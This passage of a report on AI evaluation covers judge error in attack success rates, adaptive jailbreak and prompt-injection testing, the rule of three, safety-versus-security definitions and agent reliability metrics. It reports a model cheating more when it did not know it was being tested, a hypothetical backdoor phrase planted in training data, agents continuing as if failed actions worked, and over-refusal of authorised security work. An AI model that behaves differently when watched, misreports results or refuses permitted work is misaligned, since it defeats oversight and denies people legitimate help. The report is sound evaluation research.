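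False positives matter most when true failures are rare. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured success rate would then average about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Errors like these could easily reverse the ranking of two very good models.

Repeated tries make the problem worse, because the judge can err on each answer. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, then about 64% of requests would have at least one flagged answer in 50 tries, even if the model never did anything harmful. Such errors could also have inflated the 83% for plain requests.

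Judges do err differently on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues collected several examples from earlier studies:

- Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely, which two judges often mistook for harm. They rarely made this mistake with other models.
- Under a judge built on fixed rules, one attack succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged, the figures were 64% and 36%, so the ranking reversed.
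- Huang and colleagues' judge flagged some replies that held nothing except a technical marker, and the team had to filter them out.

Attacks that add strings of nonsense may benefit most from such errors, because they can make a model produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the limits of the automatic monitor it used as a judge to find cases of models cheating in tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed. It told readers to treat the results as lower bounds. The formula supports this if false alarms are close to zero, because the expected rate is then TPR × *a*, which can't exceed *a*.

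### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose a tester tries an attack 100 times and it always fails. If each try had one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, the tester would still see no successes about 90% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. If a system passes every test in a random sample of ordinary use, the results can put an upper limit on how often accidents happen, but attackers don't pick their inputs at random. As *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out, an attacker may use any method and needs only one attack to work.

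A search for attacks can also fail because the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The researchers tried to break their own defence with a program that learns from its successes. It had no successes to learn from, so it couldn't tell a promising attack from a hopeless one. The researchers left these runs out of their results rather than present them as a perfect score, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claimed only that the defence resists attacks fixed in advance.

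An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees how the defended model responds, and adjusts it. Many evaluations instead use a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a model to refuse every prompt in such a set, but an attacker can still get through by rewriting one of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated searches and an online contest with more than 500 participants, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while fixed attacks succeeded in none of those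 scenarios. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

By Chouldechova and colleagues' standard, the old and new rates estimate different quantities. A rate near zero may have been a fair estimate for someone who copies last year's attacks from the internet, but it became misleading when readers took it as a measure of the defence's strength against a determined opponent. In newer work on agents, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences with low rates on fixed tests, including PIGuard and MELON, had rates of up to 50% when attackers could adapt.

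Nasr and colleagues deliberately test defences against attackers with plenty of computing power. Most real attackers give up sooner, but the aim is to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence which can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips does not offer real security in the way good encryption does. That is the right standard for a claim that a model is robust. A developer deciding whether a new safeguard was worth adding may care more about how much harder it makes an attack, and the time to a first success can then be more informative than a success rate. The UK government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between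 model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, so a simple count of which models had been broken would not have shown this progress.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes a good result weaker evidence that they will behave well in use. In one pre-release test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Such suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a small and tentative experiment suggests that it can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark. Bad results keep more of their value as evidence.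 *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

### What a sound report states

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define what they are measuring before they measure it, and to compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities. Testers should also check that compliance with each prompt would really be harmful, and publish the judge's error rates for each model and attack. Flaws in many studies can't be corrected afterwards because nobody kept detailed enough records. The team found that papers often defined the rate ambiguously and the published code often left out the calculation.

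For the imaginary bank, a usable statement might read as follows. Testers with an ordinary customer login tried to obtain the account details of 200 strangers. They made up to 50 attempts per account and could revise each attempt after reading the reply. They succeeded for six accounts, or 3%. Bank staff checked every reply that the automatic judge had flagged and a random sample of the rest. A reader needs the number of attempts to compare this 3% with a rival product's 1%, and needs the staff's checks to know whether the six leaks were real and how many others the judge had missed.

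A report should also give the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate measured in one session may not recur in another, so they recommend running the test several times. The uncertainty also depends on the number of prompts. A rate of 20% from 100 randomly chosen prompts has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. That margin covers only chance in which prompts were selected. It doesn't account for a biased judge, or for a comparison in which one attacker had 392 tries and the other had one.

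Much red-teaming doesn't need to measure how often an attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues don't require a rate from exercises that only look for examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds. If the bank's assistant reveals a stranger's balance, the bank has a fault to fix, whether the attack works every time or once in a thousand tries.

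## How testing for accidents differs from testing against attackers

The imaginary bank can estimate how often its assistant gives honest customers a wrong repayment date by taking a random sample of their questions and counting the wrong answers. The same method won't measure the danger from fraudsters, because a fraudster looks for a question that works and then sends it every time.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain the difference through probability. People can estimate accidents from a large enough sample, because the causes stay fairly stable. But if ordinary users would stumble on a fault once in a million times, an attacker who controls the route to it may be able to use it every time. In symbols, let *L*(*x*) be the harm that follows from input *x*. The two kinds of test look for different quantities:

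- accident testing: the average of *L*(*x*) over inputs drawn from ordinary use
- attack testing: the maximum of *L*(*x*) over inputs the attacker is able to send

One terrible input in ten million hardly moves the average, but it can determine the maximum.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can tell when noise has garbled it. But a person who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. An engineer could test the checksum against random noise for years without discovering this weakness. To stop an attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

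### The rule of three

Testers can still learn something definite from a run with no failures. Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen input with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that fits a clean run reasonably well, statisticians usually ask when such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

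(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can put the failure probability below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The true probability may be much lower, or zero. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody suffered in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, seizures could still affect up to about one patient in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's discussion in medicine back to 1975.

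Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench list, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, thinks critics go too far when they call such benchmarks worthless. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent prompts. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 to the same standard takes 29,956 prompts, far more than any of the eight public test sets Kaur examined contains.

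### Ten thousand clean trials and one bad phrase

Suppose the bank replays 10,000 randomly chosen customer questions, and the assistant never reveals a stranger's account details. The rule gives 3/10,000, so the bank can say that honest questions cause a leak at most about 0.03% of the time.

Suppose also that one odd phrase makes the assistant reveal any account the user names, perhaps because somebody planted it in the training data. Honest customers type it once in ten million questions. The bank's 10,000 test questions have about a 0.1% chance of including it, so the bank will almost certainly miss it. The bank would need to sample about 30 million questions at random to have a 95% chance of finding the phrase. Its statement about accidents is still correct, because the phrase causes leaks in far fewer than 0.03% of honest customers' questions. But a fraudster who learns the phrase succeeds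 on every attempt and can sell it to others.

The limit may be too loose even for accidents. If customers ask a million questions a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 leaks a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. To get more from a small test, they measure how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, including prompts that have produced none so far, and extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and these experiments simulated attackers who don't adapt, so it gives no reason to expect that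 the bank would find its phrase.

### What the bound assumes

The rule of three depends on four assumptions:

- The test questions are a random sample of what people will ask.
- The trials are independent.
- The checker notices every failure.
- The system and the way people use it don't change.

Test writers often break the second assumption by producing many versions of the same prompt. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The bank's 10,000 trials would then count as about 2,900 independent trials, and its limit would rise from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%.

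Missed failures also raise this limit. If the bank's checkers noticed only half of all leaks, it would double to 0.06%. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they read that a drug caused none.

An attacker breaks the first assumption completely. Finding no failures on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on failures on another, unless something links the two. For the same reason, a developer can't put a limit on accidents by testing a system against a list of attacks and finding no failures. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, so it is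 unknown whether they resemble real attacks.

If an expert sends 100 prompts and learns from each reply, Kaur counts this as one trial, because every prompt depends on the ones before it. Testers therefore can't make the rule apply by counting each attempted attack as a trial. How strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is secure depends on the attackers' skill. A team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one, so one failure makes the odds that a system is strong nine times higher. A team that almost never breaks anything provides hardly any evidence by failing. Laboratories can measure a team's skill by having it attack a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish the result.

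### How the work differs

The table compares the two kinds of test as a developer would run them.

| | Testing for accidents | Testing against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | A sample of ordinary use, with extra cases for rare but foreseeable conditions | Anything the attacker in the threat model could send or change |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the evidence puts the risk below a tolerable level | No natural end; the owner sets a budget or a target for effort |
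| Measure of success | How often failures happen and how bad they are | Whether any attack works, and what it costs the attacker |
| Repair | Fix the most frequent and most harmful failures first | Close the whole route, because attackers will try variations |
| Disclosure | Publish widely so that others can avoid the same fault | Tell the people who can fix it first, and hold back details until they have |
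| Retesting | After a change in the system or its use | After those changes, and whenever a new attack appears |

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that safety work can stop, at least for a time, when society tolerates the remaining risk, but work against an attacker who keeps adapting has no such stopping point, so the system's owner has to choose one. For accidents, the rule of three converts a tolerable failure rate into a number of trials. Engineers grade safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often they may fail when needed. The second-strictest grade listed in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) allows failure 0.01% to 0.1% of the time. A tester relying on trials alone would need about 3,000 without a failure to support the 0.1% figure and 30,000 to support 0.01%. In practice, engineers also examine the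 design, because software faults come from design mistakes rather than from parts that wear out at random.

A partial fix can be worthwhile for safety even when it fails as security. Filters and safety training reduce harmful answers to ordinary users, and Qi and colleagues object when people dismiss these measures because a determined attacker can get past them. The bank might cut accidental leaks by 90% with a simple filter that a fraudster could bypass in an afternoon. It should keep the filter but not tell customers that it stops fraud.

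According to Qi and colleagues, the United States often found it easier in nuclear negotiations to share safety methods than security methods, because security information could reveal weaknesses in its own facilities. Negotiators also had to specify whether they meant safety or security, since Chinese and Russian each use one word for both.

### The dispute over definitions

Lin and colleagues use "AI safety" for work on unintended harm and "AI security" for work on deliberate attacks. They want researchers to choose their methods accordingly, using cryptography and models of attackers for security, and tests under unusual conditions that don't involve an attacker for safety. This report uses the terms in nearly the same way.

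Engineers of safety-critical systems often distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm instead. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, says that safety prevents a system from harming its surroundings, and security prevents the surroundings from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to give Chinese engineers separate words for safety and security, takes the same distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Khlaaf adds that safety analysis can often include security. An analyst starts from a harm, such as a customer losing their savings, and lists everything that might cause it, including an attack.

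Security alone doesn't make an AI system safe. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that keeps patient data safe from thieves but harms patients because its judgements are biased. Safety measures still need protection from attackers. In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) calls security the foundation of safety, since an attacker who can tamper with a model can also defeat its safety measures.

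In public debate, "AI safety" often covers every kind of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific review produced with UK government support, counts malicious use as a safety risk. With such a broad term, nobody has to decide whether a new danger is a matter of safety or security. But Qi and colleagues worry that a policymaker used to the narrower meaning may leave security out of a "safety" rule without noticing. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. The US Food and Drug Administration had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity as well.

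Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object that AI companies have changed what "safety" means. In engineering, a safe system is free from intolerable risk in a particular use, and society decides what is tolerable. AI developers often use the word for alignment, meaning that a model behaves as people intend, or for limits on dangerous abilities. But a system can do what its designers intended and still hurt people. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have also changed the meaning of "red-teaming", and would call the AI version boundary or stress testing, as Khlaaf suggested in 2023.

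Their strongest argument is that safety has to be assessed for a particular setting, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The rule of three supports them, because a tester can't sample "ordinary use" until somebody specifies the use. A developer can run 10,000 trials of a general-purpose model without a failure, but the resulting limit on the failure rate may not apply in a bank, a hospital or an army. They also claim that looser definitions help companies justify rushing AI into military use, but this is harder to establish, because companies had innocent reasons to borrow familiar words too.

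### Two cases on the border

The definitions put the following two cases in different categories. In the first, a user asks a chatbot how to build a weapon and gets usable instructions. In the second, an agent told to free up disk space deletes a customer's only copy of some files.

| Way of drawing the line | Weapon instructions | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (Lin and colleagues) | Security if the user got past a safeguard; closer to safety if the model simply answered | Safety |
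| Direction of harm (Khlaaf) | Safety, since the harm falls on the outside world | Safety |
| Broad public usage | Safety | Safety |
| Breach of the owner's rules (Singhal) | Security, if the rules forbid the answer | Security, if the rules forbid the deletion |

The weapon case is hard to classify under the definition based on intention. The user means harm either way, but Lin and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a security problem and list a model's readiness to give harmful instructions under safety. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) avoids the split by putting all misuse under security. Khlaaf's direction of harm would put the case under safety, yet her later paper with Myers West says that broad misuse is not a safety hazard in the traditional engineering sense. Qi and colleagues add that a security tester would record a failure even if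 the instructions were too crude to use, because someone broke a safeguard that may later have to protect a more capable model.

Under most of the definitions, the deleted files are a safety matter. Singhal's is an exception because it defines security as the enforcement of rules, whoever or whatever breaks them. By that definition, much of what developers call safety is security, since they write the rules and then test whether the model follows them. The UK government moved in the same direction in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If the agent had broken into another company's server to find more disk space, that company would have had a security incident even though no person intended one.

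The right test depends on how the harmful input or action comes about. For weapon requests, testers need both to sample plainly worded requests, to measure how often the model answers, and to search for wording that gets past its refusals. Harm caused by an agent is harder to classify because, if the agent tries one route after another until something works, it may find faults that a random sample of tasks would rarely reach, much as an attacker would. Testers should therefore measure how often it causes damage on ordinary tasks, and also block its easy routes to see what it does next.

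The same safeguard often protects against both accidents and attackers. The bank might require a person to approve any large transfer, which would stop both fraud and mistakes by the assistant. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that whether such a rule counts as safety or security depends on the risk being considered, not the rule's wording. The bank still has to test the rule twice, once with ordinary mistakes and once with people trying to get around it.

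### When a fix for one harms the other

Suppose the bank adds a filter that blocks conversations resembling fraud. A customer writes, "Someone has my card and my password. How do I move my money now?" A fraudster might write the same thing, so the filter blocks the customer's message, and the customer loses the money while waiting on the phone.

Such errors can be common even when the filter looks accurate. If 50 of the bank's 100,000 daily conversations come from fraudsters, and the filter stops 90% of those and 1% of the others, it will block 45 conversations with fraudsters and about 1,000 with honest customers. Testers who send only attacks will report the 90% success rate without finding out that the filter also blocks honest customers.

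Security professionals have complained of the same problem. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), published on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that restrictive models hold defenders back during a live attack, while attackers face no such restrictions. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that filters have blocked requests from researchers who had the owner's permission to look for flaws. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says that confirming a flaw is dangerous is almost impossible without trying to exploit it. These practitioners' accounts don't show how often refusals cause urgent work to fail.

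Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified professionals versions of their models that refuse fewer requests. Users say that even these versions may answer a request fully one day and reject it the next. Some teams have switched to open-weight models that they run themselves. Verification also takes time, so the less restrictive versions are more useful to a security firm that applied months ago than to a hospital that has just discovered an intruder in its network.

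A safety measure can also create an opening for attackers. Lin and colleagues point out that detailed explanations of a model's decisions help engineers find faults, but may also show an attacker where the model is weak. An emergency stop protects the public from a malfunction, but anyone who gains control of it can shut down the service. If the bank lets locked-out customers regain access quickly by answering a few simple questions, fraudsters will learn the answers. After each such change, the bank needs to repeat both kinds of test, even the one that found nothing wrong before.

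## Testing reliability when nobody is attacking

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer who had relied on its chatbot. He was booking a flight to a family funeral, and the chatbot confidently told him he could claim the bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He had asked an ordinary question and was not trying to attack the chatbot. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the case as a failure that proper reliability testing could have caught.

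### What a reliability test does

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, conclude that a tester must first say what counts as a failure, what the conditions are and what evidence will support a claim of reliability. A system can fail in how it reaches a result, as when the imaginary bank's assistant pays the right refund but skips the identity check. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the assistant recognises that it lacks the information to answer and passes the customer to a person.

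The tester needs a fixed version of the system, including its tools, and a set of tasks with checkable results. The system attempts each task several times, then again with reworded instructions or faulty tools. The tester records the results, the actions taken, the cost and the system's reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University group the scores from these records into four dimensions borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

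### Consistency

Let *p* be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. Its consistency on that task is:

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for that task, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The tester averages these scores over all tasks.

Suppose two assistants each complete 60% of the bank's tasks. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other completes each task three times out of five and scores 0.04. The bank can send the 40 tasks the first assistant fails to its staff, but it can't predict which customers the second assistant will fail.

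Rabanser and colleagues also compare the agent's actions, the order of those actions and the resources used. For resources, they divide the standard deviation of the amount used by its mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is e^(−CV), so a standard deviation half as large as the mean gives about 0.61. A company can't easily budget for an agent that uses 50 times as much computing on one run as on the next.

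### Robustness

Robustness is the ratio of two success rates, capped at 1:

success rate under changed conditions / success rate under normal conditions

If the assistant completes 80% of tasks normally and 68% when customers word their requests differently, it scores 0.85. The Princeton team introduced faults such as timeouts into the agent's tools, changed the format of data such as dates, and reworded instructions with the kinds of typos and abbreviations that real users make.

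### Predictability

After each task, the tester asks the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. Let *c* be its stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is:

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but staff can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. This assistant scores 0.79. An equally accurate assistant that states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97, and staff could catch its mistakes by checking the low-confidence answers.

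### Safety as the severity of failures

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm follows:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If the assistant breaks a rule in four tasks out of 100, three times at low severity and once at high, the average severity is about 0.44. Its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98.

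The overall reliability score averages three of the four dimensions. The team left out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score has some of the same weakness. The worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, although deleting a database can easily do more than four times the harm of misnaming a folder.

### How far reliability lagged behind capability

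The Princeton team released the study in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers of an airline, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, to remove one source of random variation.

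The table gives the range across the 15 agents, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of tasks completed) | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The overall scores are somewhat misleading evidence for this because robustness was already high in the weakest agents and had little room to rise. Predictability nearly doubled, but an agent can improve that score just by being right more often. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

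The consistency results support the conclusion more directly. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for giving the same outcome on repeated runs, because it failed most tasks every time. An agent with 71.1% accuracy scored only 0.71. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in different orders, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The most accurate agent was also poor at telling its successes from its failures, scoring 0.54 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

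Rewording the instructions caused more trouble than faulty tools, which most agents seemed to handle well. But the fault test was mild. In the team's published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, and the testing software retries those calls up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as errors.

Scores also varied between benchmarks. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The team also had to make corrections, because its first consistency formula gave zero to any task with mixed results and some agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers online.

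### Results on later models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times with a simulated customer or employee. An attempt succeeded only if the right records changed and no others did.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
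|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once. Retrying would help someone who can recognise a correct result and undo a wrong one, but not a customer whose booking the agent has already cancelled by mistake.

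Training can narrow this gap. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks of this kind, which raised its average success rate to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, found that the share of tasks the model completed at least once in 20 attempts barely changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do.

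Coding agents show similar variation. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 programming tasks, five times each, and awarded partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. The team chose tasks that current models find difficult, so an ordinary programmer would probably see fewer failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which counts only passes and failures, reports that of 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 were passed every time. The average over all tasks hid this because runs that scored above the original result offset those that scored below it.

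### Long tasks and large numbers

Small failure rates add up when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability:

*p*^*n*

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps.

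This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, the effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the agent completes a hundred-step task about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues found that agents often don't recover this way. On average, about 80% of a model's failures mainly involved an agent that couldn't get past a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and some agents carried on as if a failed action had worked. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying failure rates together when several agents check one another's work, because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases.

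Failures also add up across users. A service that handles 20 million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 will fail 200 times a day on average. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests with no failures would exclude only failure rates above 0.1%, or 20,000 failures a day for this service.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it stops mattering how it fails. Even 99.999% reliability would allow the 200 daily failures in this example. A company might accept 200 clumsy replies a day, but not 200 payments to the wrong person.

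### Rare disasters and the ability to recover

Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two assistants each fail on 1% of tasks. Every failure by the first costs the bank $10. Of every 1,000 failures by the second, 999 cost $1 each and one costs $1 million, for an average of about $1,001. If the bank tests the second assistant until it has seen 100 failures, there is about a 90% chance that it will see only $1 failures. It would then estimate the average cost at $1 and choose the more dangerous assistant.

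Engineers therefore also test the conditions most likely to cause the worst failures, and may reject a system because of what they find. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that can reject an agent for unstable results or worst failures that are too severe, even when the agent meets the usual performance targets.

For systems that act or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the Princeton team's four. One is recoverability, which is how well people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Testers can measure how long it takes on average to detect a fault and to repair it, and what share of harmful changes can be undone. If the bank's assistant sends a transfer to the wrong account, the bank may be able to reverse it after a minute but not after a month.

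Governability is whether people can inspect and limit the system's decisions over time. Suppose the assistant has stored an outdated fee in its memory. The bank needs to trace where the figure came from, delete it and confirm that the assistant no longer uses it. Pan and colleagues also want a separate program, which the agent cannot switch off, to check the agent's actions before they take effect.

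*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum acceptable result before the test, and keeping scores separate so that a good one can't make up for a bad one. If the bank decides beforehand that it must be able to reverse 99% of mistaken transfers within an hour, it can't lower the standard after seeing that the assistant managed 95%.

### When conditions change after release

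A test result applies to a particular version of a system and a particular group of users. Suppose the bank's assistant gives wrong answers to 2% of questions in English and 10% of questions in other languages. If 5% of questions come in other languages, the assistant's overall failure rate is 2.4%. If the bank expands and that share reaches 30%, the rate rises to 4.4%, even though nobody has changed the assistant. The Princeton team's rewordings would not have revealed this risk, because they imitated typos and informal writing rather than other languages.

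Changes to models, tools and documents can also make earlier test results obsolete. If a database switches its date format from 2025-01-15 to "Jan 15, 2025", an agent that relied on the old format may begin to make mistakes. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current, so a technician carries out the wrong repair. Such failures can occur even when each part works as designed, so the developer has to record every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources, and retest whatever the change affects.

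Monitoring after release can catch changes that nobody planned for, but counts of failures are hard to interpret without a record of how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars that companies tested on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported that its cars left self-driving mode 224 times, compared with 58 for Zoox. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was only 0.083 per 1,000 miles, against 0.593 for Zoox. Collections of AI incidents usually have no equivalent of mileage, such as the number of tasks or hours of use, so they can show how agents fail but not how often.

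### Why red-team prompts give the wrong rate

Red-teamers choose unusual prompts to find failures quickly, so the share of those prompts that cause a failure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

Suppose 1% of customers' questions to the bank's assistant contain a false assumption. The assistant gets half of these wrong, and 0.5% of all other questions. Its everyday failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%. A red team that noticed the weakness and sent only questions with false assumptions would record a failure rate of 50%.

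Milletarì and Kundu explain that running the same prompts more often gives a more precise success rate for the chosen tasks but can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Repetition can also make the result look more certain than it is. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and estimated an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error was about seven percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

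Red-team findings can still improve a reliability test. Once the red team has found that the assistant mishandles questions based on false assumptions, the bank can check real conversations to see how often customers ask such questions, and include them in its sample at the same rate.

### Do benchmark averages already measure reliability?

A model's average benchmark score doesn't show how reliable it is, because two models with the same average can fail in very different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do. Many people expect better models to solve this problem without separate tests. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

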